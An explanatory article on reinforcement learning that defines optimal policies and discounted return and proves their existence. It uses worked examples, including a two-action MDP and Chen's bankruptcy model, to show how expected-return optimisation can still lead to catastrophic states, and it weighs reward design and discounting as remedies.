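# Optimal policies, expected discounted return and catastrophic states

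## How an optimal policy is defined

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from rewards how to act. At each step the agent observes its current state, chooses an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state. A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action. A policy is optimal if it earns at least as much reward as any other, on average and over time, whatever state the agent starts in. The mathematics comes from operations research in the 1950s, when Richard Bellman and others worked out how to break a long series of decisions into single steps. Economists, engineers and health researchers also use it.

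Because optimality in this sense concerns average reward, an agent can follow an optimal policy, know everything about its environment, make no mistake in its calculations, and still be certain to end in a catastrophic state. Once the terms have exact definitions, an example with two actions can prove this.

### States, rewards and returns

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities P(s′|s,a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of their standard introductory textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, treat this as a requirement on how the state is described rather than a claim about the world. The state has to include everything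 about the past that affects the future. If an old pump fails more often than a new one, the pump's age belongs in the state. The results below are about finite MDPs, which have finitely many states, actions and rewards, because the theory is simplest for them.

A run of the agent produces a sequence of rewards R₁, R₂, R₃ and so on. The return is their sum, with each reward multiplied by the discount factor γ once for every step of delay:

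G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. When γ = 0, only the next reward counts, and as γ approaches 1, distant rewards count almost as much as near ones. A constant reward of 1 per step gives a return of 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99. The quantity 1/(1−γ) is also roughly the number of steps over which rewards still matter, and is called the effective horizon.

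The usual reason for discounting rewards is that their sum over an endless future can otherwise be infinite. MIT's *Markov Decision Processes* (2024), a chapter of lecture notes, compares a policy that earns 1 at every step with one that earns 2. The second should be better, but both totals are infinite. With γ = 0.99, the discounted totals are 100 and 200. Discounting is not the only solution. Puterman's *Markov Decision Processes* has separate chapters on discounted reward, total reward and average reward, and Puterman and Chan's *Markov Decision Processes and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps that division. A policy is therefore optimal only with respect to a criterion, which here is the expected discounted return.

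The word "expected" matters because the return is a random quantity. The same policy, started twice from the same state, can produce two different runs. To compare policies the theory replaces the return by its average. The state-value of s under a policy π is the expected return when the agent starts in s and follows π:

Vπ(s) = E[G | start in s, follow π]

The action-value is the same average for an agent that begins with some particular action a and follows π only afterwards:

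Qπ(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) Vπ(s′)

Here r(s,a) is the expected reward of the action, and the sum runs over all possible next states s′. If π picks the action π(s) in state s, then Vπ(s) is simply Qπ(s,π(s)), which gives the Bellman equation for π:

Vπ(s) = r(s,π(s)) + γ Σ P(s′|s,π(s)) Vπ(s′)

The value of a state is the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. If the policy randomises, one averages both terms over its actions. With n states, this gives n linear equations in n unknowns, which anyone who knows the transition probabilities can solve without running the agent.

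A five-by-five grid in Sutton and Barto, with γ = 0.9, shows how much a state's value depends on the policy. Any move out of one special cell, A, gives a reward of 10 and puts the agent four rows down, at the bottom edge. Leaving a second special cell gives a reward of 5, and bumping into an edge gives −1. Under a policy that moves at random, A has a value of only 8.8, less than the immediate reward of 10, because the agent lands where it is likely to bump into the edge. Under the best policy, the agent walks straight back up and collects the 10 again every five steps, so A has a value of 10/(1−0.9⁵) ≈ 24.4.

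### Best in every state at once

A policy π is at least as good as π′ if Vπ(s) ≥ Vπ′(s) in every state s. This ordering is only partial, so some pairs of policies can't be ranked. Suppose an MDP consists of two rooms with no door between them, and in either room the agent can work for a reward of 1 per step or rest for a reward of 0. One policy works in the left room and rests in the right, and another does the opposite. The first policy has a higher value in the left room and the second has a higher value in the right, so neither is at least as good as the other.

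An optimal policy is one whose value in every state is at least as high as that of any other policy. This comparison only partially orders policies, and a partial order need not have a top element. In the two-room example, the optimal policy is to work in both rooms. But in most MDPs, runs from different starting states pass through the same intermediate state, where a memoryless policy must treat them all alike. One could imagine that the action that suits runs from one starting state is bad for runs from another. Szepesvári (2023) warns in *Markov Decision Processes* that the existence of an optimal policy is not obvious.

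Two features of the set-up remove the conflict. By the Markov property, the agent's prospects from the intermediate state do not depend on how it got there. And because the return is a sum, the rewards already collected contribute a fixed amount that later choices cannot change. The best way to continue is therefore the same for every run that reaches the state. Bellman stated this in 1957 as his principle of optimality, which holds that whatever the first decision was, the remaining decisions of an optimal policy must be optimal for the state that results.

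### Why an optimal policy exists

The principle makes the result plausible, but it takes for granted that an optimal policy is there to have properties. Szepesvári gives a full proof for finite MDPs with γ below 1. It begins by taking each state separately and asking for the best value that any policy could reach from there:

V∗(s) = supremum of Vπ(s) over all policies π

The supremum is the smallest number that no policy's expected return exceeds. The proof uses it instead of a maximum because we have not yet shown that any policy attains it. The comparison includes policies that randomise and policies that remember the whole history of the run. V∗ is finite because the absolute value of any return is at most the largest absolute reward divided by 1−γ. But the best values in different states could still come from different policies.

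The next step is to show that V∗ satisfies the Bellman optimality equation:

V∗(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V∗(s′) ]

No policy can do better than the right-hand side, because it earns the expected reward of its first action and then, by the definition of V∗, can earn at most V∗(s′) from the next state s′ onwards. Some policies come arbitrarily close to the right-hand side. Suppose the agent takes the maximising action first and then, from the next state s′, follows a policy whose value there is within some small ε of V∗(s′). Its return falls short of the right-hand side by at most γε in expectation. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, the two sides are equal.

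Now treat the right-hand side as a machine for turning one list of values into another. Feed in any list V, one number for each state, and the Bellman operator T returns a new list:

(TV)(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) ]

In this notation the optimality equation is V∗ = TV∗, so V∗ is a fixed point of T, a list that T leaves unchanged. It is the only fixed point because T brings any two different lists closer together. If the distance between two lists U and V is the largest gap between them in any state, applying T to both reduces that distance to at most γ times its original value. For a given state and action, the reward r(s,a) is the same in both calculations and cancels. This leaves γ times a weighted average of the gaps U(s′)−V(s′), and the average cannot exceed the largest gap. Maximising over actions cannot increase the difference, because the maximums of two lists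 never differ by more than the largest gap between matching entries.

T has at most one fixed point. If it had two at distance d from each other, applying T would leave both unchanged but also bring them within γd of each other, which is possible only if d is 0, since γ is below 1. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, applying T repeatedly to any starting list gives an error after n rounds of at most γⁿ times the initial error. At γ = 0.99, at most about 0.004% of the initial error remains after a thousand rounds. This procedure is called value iteration. Lloyd Shapley's 1953 paper on stochastic games already contained it as a special case, though people recognised this only later. *Markov Decision Problems*, a textbook chapter that prepares readers for stochastic games, also uses contraction mappings to obtain an optimal strategy.

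It remains to find a policy with the value V∗. In each state, let π pick an action that attains the maximum in the optimality equation, which is always possible because there are finitely many actions. This policy is greedy with respect to V∗, meaning that it chooses actions by looking one step ahead and using V∗ as the value of the next state. Let Tπ be the operator that works like T but uses π's action in place of the maximum. Since π's action attains the maximum, TπV∗ = TV∗ = V∗, so V∗ is a fixed point of Tπ. Like T, Tπ shrinks distances by a factor of γ, so it has only one fixed point, which is Vπ by the Bellman equation for π. Hence Vπ = V∗.

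The policy π is deterministic because it assigns one action to each state, and stationary because that action depends only on the current state. Its value in every state is the highest that any policy could achieve, including policies with unlimited memory. An MDP may have several optimal policies when actions tie, but they all have the same values V∗.

The textbook states the theorem without this argument. Flemming (2024), in *Notes on finite MDPs, Bellman equations and policy improvement à la Sutton/Barto*, offers a proof of existence that uses Zorn's lemma, a tool of set theory, instead of contractions, but the proof has a gap. Zorn's lemma yields a maximal policy, one that no other policy improves on. Because policies are only partially ordered, a maximal policy need not be at least as good as all others, as an optimal policy must be. If the two half-idle policies in the example of the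 rooms were the only ones available, both would be maximal and neither would be optimal. Flemming's later theorems can close the gap. They imply that the values of any maximal policy solve the optimality equation and that this equation has only one solution, so all maximal policies share the same values. Since every policy has some maximal policy at least as good as it, every maximal policy is optimal.

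Flemming also gives an example of what goes wrong without discounting. An agent in a corridor of three cells receives a reward of 1 on reaching cell 3, where the run ends, and 0 otherwise. With γ = 1, going left first and right later gives the same return as going right at once, so every action in cells 1 and 2 has an optimal action-value of 1. An agent that paces between those two cells for ever therefore chooses a maximising action at each step but never receives the reward. With any γ below 1, going right at once gives a higher return, because a detour delays the reward.

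### Catastrophic states

A catastrophic state is one that the agent must not enter, because the harm is grave and irreversible. Modellers add this label, since the definition of an MDP gives states only transition probabilities and rewards. They usually make such a state absorbing, which means that the agent never leaves it.

Textbook failures are mostly milder. Sutton and Barto describe a robot that collects empty cans. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring it one, or, when its battery is low, go back to recharge. Searching on a low battery finds more cans than waiting does, but may run the battery flat. If that happens, the robot gets a reward of −3, somebody rescues it, and it starts again with a full battery. In their pole-balancing task, the pole is returned to vertical after each fall. Since failures like these can recur, it makes sense to ask how many are worth accepting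 for a given amount of work. The average over a long run describes what the robot's owner will experience.

An absorbing state is different because the agent enters it at most once in a run. Sutton and Barto model the end of an episode as an absorbing state that leads only to itself and always gives zero reward, so that one notation covers both tasks that end and tasks that go on forever. A catastrophe that gives zero reward forever has the same form. A finished game of chess and a wrecked plant can therefore be mathematically the same state, and differ only in the rewards the agent receives on the way there.

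What people want to know about a catastrophic state is usually how likely the agent is to end up there. The catastrophe probability of a policy is the probability that it ever enters a catastrophic state:

Pr(the state at time t is catastrophic, for some t)

There is no γ in this definition, and no reward. A catastrophe at step 1,000 counts for as much as one at step 1.

### The two-action example

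The smallest MDP that uses all of these definitions has one ordinary state and one catastrophic state. In the ordinary state, the agent can take a safe action or a risky one. The safe action gives a reward of 1 and leaves the agent in the ordinary state. The risky action gives a reward of 2, then moves the agent to the catastrophic state with probability p and otherwise leaves it in the ordinary state. The catastrophic state is absorbing, and the reward there is 0 at every step.

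By the existence theorem some deterministic stationary policy is optimal, and there are only two candidates: always take the safe action, or always take the risky one. The Bellman equation gives the value of each in the ordinary state. For the safe policy,

V = 1 + γV, so V = 1/(1−γ)

For the risky policy the catastrophic state contributes p × 0, and

V = 2 + γ(1−p)V, so V = 2/(1−γ(1−p))

If γ = 0.99 and p = 0.005, a risk of one in two hundred at each step, the safe policy is worth 1/0.01 = 100 and the risky policy is worth 2/0.01495, or about 133.8. The optimal policy therefore takes the risk at every step where there is a choice.

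The agent survives n risky steps with probability (1−p)ⁿ = 0.995ⁿ. This is about 61% after 100 steps and 0.7% after 1,000, and it goes to zero as n grows.

| Policy | Value | Catastrophe within 100 steps | Within 1,000 steps | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always risky (optimal) | 133.8 | 39.4% | 99.3% | 100% |

A policy can be optimal even though it is certain to end in catastrophe, as the arithmetic of a single step shows. The risky action yields 1 more than the safe one, but with probability 0.005 the agent loses its whole future, which is worth 0.99 × 133.8, or about 132.4, under the optimal policy. The expected loss is therefore 0.66, so the risk is worth taking by a margin of 0.34. If the agent survives, it is in the same state and faces the same choice, so even after 900 risky steps it has no more reason to stop than it had at the start. At this γ,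 the risky policy is optimal for any p below about 0.0101, a limit that depends on the discount factor.

About 71% of risky runs have a higher return than the safe policy, so the high average doesn't come from a few lucky runs. A risky run that meets its catastrophe on step N has a return of 200 × (1−0.99ᴺ), which exceeds the safe policy's 100 when N is at least 69. The other 29% of risky runs return less than 100, and the worst possible return is 2.

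The catastrophic state's reward of 0 in the example has no meaning by itself, because adding the same constant to every reward in a continuing task leaves the relative values of all states unchanged under any policy. Sutton and Barto set the proof as an exercise. Subtracting 1 from every reward makes the safe action's reward 0, the risky action's 1, and the catastrophic state's −1 at every step forever, which gives that state a value of −100. The safe policy then has a value of 0 and the risky policy 33.8. The gap between them is the same as before, and so is the optimal policy, although the catastrophe now has a large negative value. A modeller could choose a still larger penalty, but whether any penalty is large enough to act as a prohibition is disputed.

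Faulty learning does not explain the result either, because the agent in the two-action example has the exact probabilities and the exact solution. More training or a better model would only make it surer of the risky action. In practice, agents only approximate optimal policies. Sutton and Barto point out that solving the optimality equation directly requires accurate knowledge of the environment, enough computing power and states with the Markov property, and that real tasks rarely offer all three. They count it as an advantage of reinforcement learning that an agent can put its effort into the states it meets often and neglect those it hardly ever meets. TD-Gammon, for example, played backgammon with exceptional skill but may have made very bad decisions in positions that never came up against experts. Neglecting rare states is a separate concern when one of them is an absorbing catastrophe,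 which the agent meets at most once.

In the formula for the risky policy's value, the chance of a catastrophe that ends everything can also be read as a slightly faster rate of discounting. *Infinite horizon MDPs*, a set of lecture notes, explains discounting with a machine that earns a dollar a day and has a probability p of breaking down at the end of each day. Tomorrow's expected earnings are 1−p, so the chance of a breakdown acts just like a discount factor of 1−p. In the two-action example, the two kinds of discount multiply, so the risky policy has exactly the same value as a guaranteed income of 2 per step at a discount factor of 0.99 × 0.995 = 0.98505.

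For the same reason, a policy's catastrophe probability can't be inferred from its value. Suppose a harmless action gave a reward of 1.338 at every step. At γ = 0.99, its value would be 133.8, the same as the risky policy's, but its catastrophe probability would be 0 instead of 1. The value is the expected discounted return, so the catastrophe probability, h, has to be calculated separately. On each step, the risky policy either meets the catastrophe, with probability p, or returns to the same state, so h = p + (1−p)h. For any p above zero, the only solution is h = 1.

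## The case that maximising expected return is enough

The rewards in the two-action example would suit a light bulb. Running the bulb brighter gives twice as much light but wears out the filament sooner, and when the bulb fails, its owner loses only the light it would still have given. The risky policy is reasonable there, even though the bulb is certain to burn out. If the absorbing state is a chemical plant that has exploded, the same rewards are absurd, because they include no penalty for the explosion beyond the lost production. Defenders of expected return conclude that the agent optimised correctly and the designer gave it the wrong reward function. Their remedy is to give the explosion a reward that reflects how bad it is, and to keep maximising expected return.

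This argument relies on the reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton, a co-author of the textbook, put forward in 2004. It holds that all our goals and purposes "can be well thought of" as maximising the expected sum of a single number, the reward, that the agent receives over time. Avoiding a catastrophe is a goal, so if the hypothesis is true, some reward function expresses that goal.

The reward hypothesis is too vague in this form to prove or refute. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) make it precise in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* and prove which goals a reward function can express.

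### From preferences to rewards

Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a preference ordering over histories, which are finite sequences of observation-action pairs. Because chance affects what happens, the ordering compares lotteries over histories, such as a 99% chance of one history and a 1% chance of another. One policy is at least as good as another if, for every length from some point onwards, the lottery it produces over histories of that length is at least as good as the other's.

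The rewards have to be Markov, meaning each step's reward depends only on that step. The discount may vary from step to step. A discount of 1 throughout gives an undiscounted total, a constant below 1 gives the usual discounted return, and a discount of 0 at some step ends an episode there. The theorem is that such rewards and discounts can represent a preference ordering if and only if the ordering satisfies five axioms.

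The first axiom, completeness, requires that the designer either prefers one of any two lotteries or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.

Independence requires that a preference between two options stay the same when each is mixed with the same chance of a third outcome. Suppose a plant's operator prefers a slow start-up to a fast one. If a coin toss will decide whether the plant starts up or stays shut for the day, the operator should still prefer the slow start-up, because the chance of closure is the same whichever start-up the operator chooses.

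Under continuity, if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. Let A be a very profitable year, B an ordinary year and C an explosion. At some probability of an explosion, perhaps a tiny one, the operator must then be indifferent between the ordinary year and a gamble between the profitable year and the explosion. People disagree about whether anyone has to accept this when C is a catastrophe.

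John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that an ordering satisfies these four axioms exactly when there is a utility function u that gives each history a number, such that the better of two lotteries is always the one with the higher expected utility. This is the best argument for using an average, because it follows from the axioms even if the designer does not start out caring about averages. Maximising expected utility is also compatible with a strong dislike of risk in money or output, since the designer can give a ruinous history a very low utility.

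With four axioms, one can already define the reward for a step as the change in utility when that step extends the history. But this reward can depend on everything that happened before, so calculating it may take a complete record of the run. The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, makes the record unnecessary. It requires that putting the same step t in front of two lotteries multiplies the strength of the preference between them by γ(t). If A is better than B by 10 units and γ(t) = 0.99, then t followed by A is better than t followed by B by 9.9 units. A preference ordering has no units, so Bowling and colleagues express the same idea as indifference between two mixtures:

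w(t·A) + (1−w)B ∼ w(t·B) + (1−w)A

Here t·A is the step t followed by A, and ∼ means that the designer is indifferent. The probability w is 1/(1+γ(t)), so 1−w equals γ(t) times w. When γ(t) = 1, each side is a fair coin toss. One toss gives either t·A or B, and the other gives either t·B or A. In both tosses, A and B are equally likely and t occurs with probability 1/2. The tosses differ only in whether t delays A or B, and the designer must be indifferent between them.

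The proof is short. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem supplies a utility function u, and we can choose its zero point so that the empty history has utility 0. Let r(t) be the utility of the history that consists of the single step t. Now take A in the fifth axiom to be any history h, and B to be the empty history. The two mixtures must have the same expected utility, and multiplying both sides by 1+γ(t) gives

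u(t·h) + γ(t) × 0 = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

So the utility of a history is the reward for its first step plus the discounted utility of the rest, just as in the Bellman equation. For a history of three steps, applying this repeatedly gives

u = r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃)

which is a discounted return. In the other direction, if utilities have this form, then u(t·h) − γ(t)u(h) equals r(t) whatever h is. It is therefore the same for any two histories, and rearranging that equality gives the fifth axiom. The first four follow from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

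This is a strong defence of the criterion for a designer whose preferences satisfy the axioms. If she thinks the risky policy in the two-action example is worse than the safe one, then rewards of 2, 1 and 0 do not represent her preferences, and the theorem guarantees that other rewards do. A penalty for the catastrophe is then part of describing her preferences accurately, and a large enough penalty makes the safe policy optimal in that example.

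The theorem does not fully justify the standard definition of an optimal policy, which uses the same γ at every step. Bowling and colleagues cite an argument by Silviu Pitis that a fixed discount cannot capture every preference we might consider rational. The result also depends on how one connects rewards to preferences. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) call comparing policies by their eventual outcomes a natural choice of rule, but only one of several.

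Some goals that look reasonable break the fifth axiom. Suppose a robot should go out of a building by one door and come back by the other, in either order. Coming back by the right door is better if it went out by the left, and worse if it went out by the right. The robot's first step therefore reverses the preference between the same two continuations. Multiplying a preference by a number between 0 and 1 can weaken or erase it, but can't reverse it. Abel and others published an abstract version of this example in 2021, and later showed that enlarging the state solves the problem. The robot's state has to include the door it went out by, just as a pump's state has to include its age.

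### Caution from ordinary rewards

Maximising expected return can also make an agent cautious without any added aversion to risk. The two-action example does not show this because its agent is always in the same state, so acting cautiously now does not make it safer later. In many tasks, a cautious step takes the agent further from danger.

Chen (2026) studies a task of this kind in *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States*, a preprint from June. The state is a whole number, which we can think of as a firm's cash reserve. If the reserve falls to 0 or below, the firm is bankrupt for good. A safe action changes the reserve by a fixed amount, while a risky action either raises or lowers it by a larger amount. The reward is the change in the reserve, so a gain of 20 is worth exactly 20 times a gain of 1.

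In Chen's main example of a growing firm, the safe action adds 1. The risky action adds 24 with probability 0.65 and otherwise subtracts 30, for an average gain of 0.65 × 24 − 0.35 × 30 = 5.1, about five times that of the safe action. But with a discount factor of 0.95 and a value of −100 for bankruptcy, the optimal policy takes the safe action in all of the 30 states nearest bankruptcy, where a single loss would bankrupt the firm, and takes the risky action only in states further away.

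From state 31 upwards, a loss leaves the firm with at least 1. If it lands in the safe zone, it climbs back one unit at a time before gambling again. The firm therefore never goes bankrupt, so this policy is optimal and has a catastrophe probability of 0. The safe steps are worth taking because they lead to a position far from bankruptcy, where the firm can expect a return of close to 5.1/0.05 = 102. A fatal loss would replace that with −100.

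The agent needs no special term for risk, but the −100 for bankruptcy is part of what keeps it completely safe. If bankruptcy had a value of 0, a bankrupt firm would lose only its reserve and its future. The firm would still play safe in state 30, because one safe step is enough to make the next loss survivable. In state 7, however, gambling at once would be better than walking to state 31. The walk takes 24 safe steps and is worth about 14.2 + 0.292V(31). A successful gamble reaches state 31 in one step, so the gamble is worth 5.1 + 0.6175V(31), which is higher whenever V(31) is above 28. V(31) would be at least 30 even if the firm kept to Chen's policy from there on.

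Chen also measures the ratio of how much a loss lowers the agent's value to how much a win raises it. Far from bankruptcy the ratio is about 2.23, although the loss is only 1.25 times the size of the win. If wins and losses were the same size, the ratio would still be 2.14. These figures are close to the 2.25 that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman estimated for people. Their prospect theory includes the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains. Chen does not claim that the model explains human behaviour. A high ratio also does not by itself make the agent cautious, since far from bankruptcy it still takes every gamble.

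The ratio has a formula. Far from bankruptcy, the gap between the agent's value and 102 shrinks by a constant factor z each time the reserve grows by 24. The Bellman equation then requires

0.95 × (0.65z + 0.35z^(−1.25)) = 1

which gives z ≈ 0.60, and the ratio is (z^(−1.25) − 1)/(1 − z) ≈ 2.23. The value of bankruptcy does not appear in it. Across 343 solutions for growing firms, the general formula had a median error of 0.14%.

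Chen solved 495 configurations, varying the probabilities, payoffs, discount factor and value of catastrophe. Every configuration has a single line of states and two actions, which limits the breadth of the test. In a separate test, an agent that did not know the probabilities learned values that correlated 0.98 with the exact ones in the growth case. It trained for 500,000 episodes, each ending if the agent went bankrupt, so this kind of learning is acceptable only in a simulation.

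### When every action loses ground

The same criterion produces the opposite behaviour in a failing firm. In Chen's main example of decline, the safe action loses 16. The risky action gains 30 with probability 0.4 and otherwise loses 50, for an average loss of 18. The discount factor is again 0.95, and bankruptcy now has a value of −100,000. The safe action is slightly better over a single step, but the optimal agent gambles in the 16 states nearest bankruptcy. It gambled in the states nearest catastrophe in all 69 decline configurations Chen tested.

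In those 16 states the agent gambles because discounting makes a later bankruptcy less bad. The safe action leads straight to bankruptcy, which contributes 0.95 × −100,000 = −95,000 to the return. A successful gamble delays bankruptcy by at least two more steps, so it contributes no worse than about −85,700. With a 40% chance of success, the gamble's expected return is about −91,300 at worst, ignoring the much smaller gains and losses along the way.

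Gambling does not lower the probability of bankruptcy here, because both actions lose money on average and the firm eventually goes bankrupt with probability 1 under any policy. The agent can only affect when this happens. Making bankruptcy ten times as bad would make the advantage of delaying it about ten times as large, so a harsher penalty would give the agent more reason to gamble.

Defenders of expected return can accept this. When ruin is certain and the harm is the same whenever it comes, the designer may want the agent to gamble on a small chance of delaying it, much as a dying patient may choose a dangerous operation. If the designer would prefer an orderly closure, the model is wrong, because it has no such action and gives no reward for one. But this is still a problem for anyone who expects a large penalty to make an agent careful, since the penalty makes Chen's agent careful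 only where it can avoid ruin.

*A marker of biological ageing predicts adult risk preference in European starlings* describes a similar prediction from biology, the "energy budget rule", under which an animal should avoid risk when it is getting enough food and seek risk when it is not. Experiments have only weakly supported the rule, so the reversal is better established for optimal policies than for animal behaviour.

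### What the designer must supply

The view relies heavily on the designer. A reward function can penalise an explosion only if the designer has thought of explosions and can detect one. Bowling and colleagues extend their theorem to designers who observe things the agent does not and calculate the rewards from their own observations. This helps if a plant's control room has a gas sensor that the agent cannot read, but not if nobody has installed a sensor.

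The designer also has to decide how bad the catastrophe is relative to other outcomes. Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm for constructing rewards from preferences. It compares each outcome with mixtures of the best and worst outcomes and adjusts the probabilities until the designer is indifferent between the outcome and the mixture. If the worst outcome is a catastrophe, she has to say what chance of it she would accept in exchange for a chance of the best outcome.

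Published reward functions suggest that people find this hard. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications that apply reinforcement learning to self-driving cars. One of their tests finds a reward function's indifference point, the crash risk at which driving and not driving are worth the same. By this test, even the most risk-averse reward function would favour driving if the car crashed 2,000 times as often as drunk drivers aged 16 and 17. The designers did not intend to accept that risk, which followed from numbers they had chosen for other reasons.

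Thirteen of the 19 publications also rewarded driving behaviour that usually accompanies good results, instead of the results themselves. One, for example, penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably. Knox and colleagues add that designers commonly judge a reward function by training an agent on it and looking for bad behaviour. Outside a simulation, that method can't safely reveal that a catastrophe has been given the wrong penalty, because the agent would have to cause the catastrophe first.

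A defender can reply that all of these are faults in reward functions, as the view predicts. That is true, but any failure could be blamed on a bad reward function, so the reply gives no reason to expect that the next reward function will be better. Even people who agree that an adequate reward function exists can disagree about how close anyone is to writing it. The online essay *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* criticises a 2025 book chapter by David Silver and Sutton on this point. According to the essay, they think that making powerful future AI systems follow human commands or care about human welfare is a straightforward problem, already solved in outline, and the essay strongly disagrees.

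Finally, the designer's preferences have to satisfy the axioms, and some people would reject one of them on reflection. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) point out that the completeness axiom excludes values that cannot be compared, and some philosophers think happiness and justice are such values. A designer who thinks no amount of electricity can be weighed against a death has incomplete preferences if she means that the two are incomparable. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan also note that the independence axiom excludes risk-sensitive goals.

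Skalse and Abate prove in *The Reward Hypothesis is False* that no single Markov reward function can express certain tasks that have several objectives, involve aversion to risk, or depend on what the agent could do as well as what it does. Their result is compatible with the theorem of Bowling and colleagues, who agree that some goals violate the axioms and give constrained MDPs as an example. The disagreement is about whether such goals are defective or the hypothesis is too narrow. If a designer insists on a fixed limit on the probability of catastrophe, there may be no Markov reward function that expresses this goal, and then correcting the rewards will not be enough.

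## What discounting does to a distant catastrophe

At γ = 0.99, the agent in the two-action example has an effective horizon of 100 steps, but a risky run lasts 200 steps on average before the catastrophe. If the short horizon is the problem, designers can raise γ and leave the rewards unchanged, because the safe policy becomes optimal under the same rewards once γ is high enough. How far they can raise it depends partly on why they chose a γ below 1.

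### Why designers discount

Discounting keeps an endless sum of rewards finite and makes the Bellman operator a contraction, which also helps agents that learn from experience. Yin, Wen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning* that without a discount the contraction property is lost and learning may diverge, particularly where the agent can cycle through states. Widely used algorithms therefore maximise the discounted return even when the designer wants the highest undiscounted total. In that case γ is a computational convenience and doesn't reflect a judgement that a late catastrophe is less bad than an early one.

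Another justification for discounting is that the process might stop, just as the machine may break down at the end of each day. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) interprets γ as the probability that a run continues for another step. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) explains that adding a terminal state can therefore turn a discounted MDP into an undiscounted one. At γ = 0.99, the agent has a 1% chance of moving to that state at each step.

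Under this reading, an absorbing catastrophe that gives a reward of 0 is no worse than an ordinary end, such as the expiry of the plant's licence. At any risky step, an ordinary end is twice as likely as an explosion, so the explosion comes first in about 33% of risky runs (0.005/0.01495). But if the plant has no real 1% chance of closing at each step, that figure is wrong, and the risky policy still has a 100% probability of catastrophe.

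### How much a distant loss counts

Suppose a plant's operator can skip an inspection, which saves 1 now but lets a pipe corrode until it bursts 1,000 steps later. At γ = 0.99, the loss from the burst is multiplied by 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000043, so skipping the inspection is optimal unless the loss exceeds about 23,000. If the burst were 2,000 steps away, the loss would have to exceed about 540 million. This is true even though the operator knows that the pipe will burst and when. A constraint on expected discounted cost would discount the loss by the same factor.

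These numbers are very sensitive to γ. Pitis (2019) notes in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* that raising γ from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of a constant income by over 10%. The same change cuts the loss needed to justify the inspection from about 23,000 to about 8,400. At γ = 0.999, a loss of 2.7 is enough. The horizon in real time also depends on the length of a step. At γ = 0.99, it is 100 days for an agent that acts once a day and less than two minutes for one that acts every second.

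Uncertainty about the hazard can make a distant loss far more important. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* considers an agent that knows the process has a constant hazard rate λ but is unsure what it is. The chance of surviving to time t is e^(−λt) if λ is known. If the agent's beliefs about λ follow a gamma distribution with parameters α and β, averaging over them gives a discount of

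(β/(β+t))^α

With α = 1 and β = 100, the expected hazard is 1% per step, about the same as at γ = 0.99. But a loss 1,000 steps away keeps 1/11 of its weight, about 2,100 times as much as at γ = 0.99, because the hazard may be so low that the plant is still running by then. This discount does not fit the standard definition of an optimal policy, because surviving for a long time is evidence of a low hazard, and so the discount rate changes during the run.

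In the two-action example, the catastrophe has no fixed date and no penalty. All the agent can lose is its future income, which is worth more when γ is higher. The safe policy is better when

1/(1−γ) > 2/(1−γ(1−p)), which simplifies to γ > 1/(1+p)

For p = 0.005, the optimal policy changes from risky to safe at γ ≈ 0.995. The effective horizon at that point is 1 + 1/p = 201 steps, one more than the average number of steps the risky policy takes to destroy the plant. With a longer horizon, the safe policy is better. At γ = 0.999, it is worth 1,000 and the risky policy about 334.

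This suggests choosing γ to match the real lifetime of whatever the agent controls. If a plant should run for 30 years and the agent makes one decision an hour, that is about 263,000 decisions. With a horizon that long, the safe policy is optimal for any p above about 1 in 263,000.

### Criteria without a fixed discount

A designer with no particular lifetime in mind can use a criterion without γ. The simplest is total reward, the expected undiscounted sum. In the two-action example, the safe policy's total is infinite and the risky policy's is 2/p = 400, so the safe policy ranks higher.

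If two policies both have infinite expected total reward, their totals can't be used to rank them, even though one may be dangerous. Suppose the agent takes the risky action for 100 steps and the safe action from then on. It has a 39% chance of destroying the plant, but in the other 61% of runs it earns 1 per step forever, so its expected total is infinite too.

Average reward separates these policies. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, define it as the limit of the expected reward per step as the run gets longer. The safe policy has an average of 1 and the risky policy an average of 0, because its total reward of 400 is spread over an endless run. The policy that gambles for 100 steps has an average of 0.61, equal to its chance of survival.

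| Policy | Value at γ = 0.99 | Value at γ = 0.999 | Total reward | Average reward | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 100 | 1,000 | infinite | 1 | 0 |
| Risky for 100 steps, then safe | 126.3 | 699 | infinite | 0.61 | 39% |
| Always risky | 133.8 | 334 | 400 | 0 | 100% |

In this example, average reward ranks the policies by their probability of catastrophe. But it ignores everything that happens in any finite stretch of time. A policy that wastes its first million steps has the same average as one that starts work at once. And if every policy ends in catastrophe, as in Chen's failing firm, they all have the same average no matter when the catastrophe happens.

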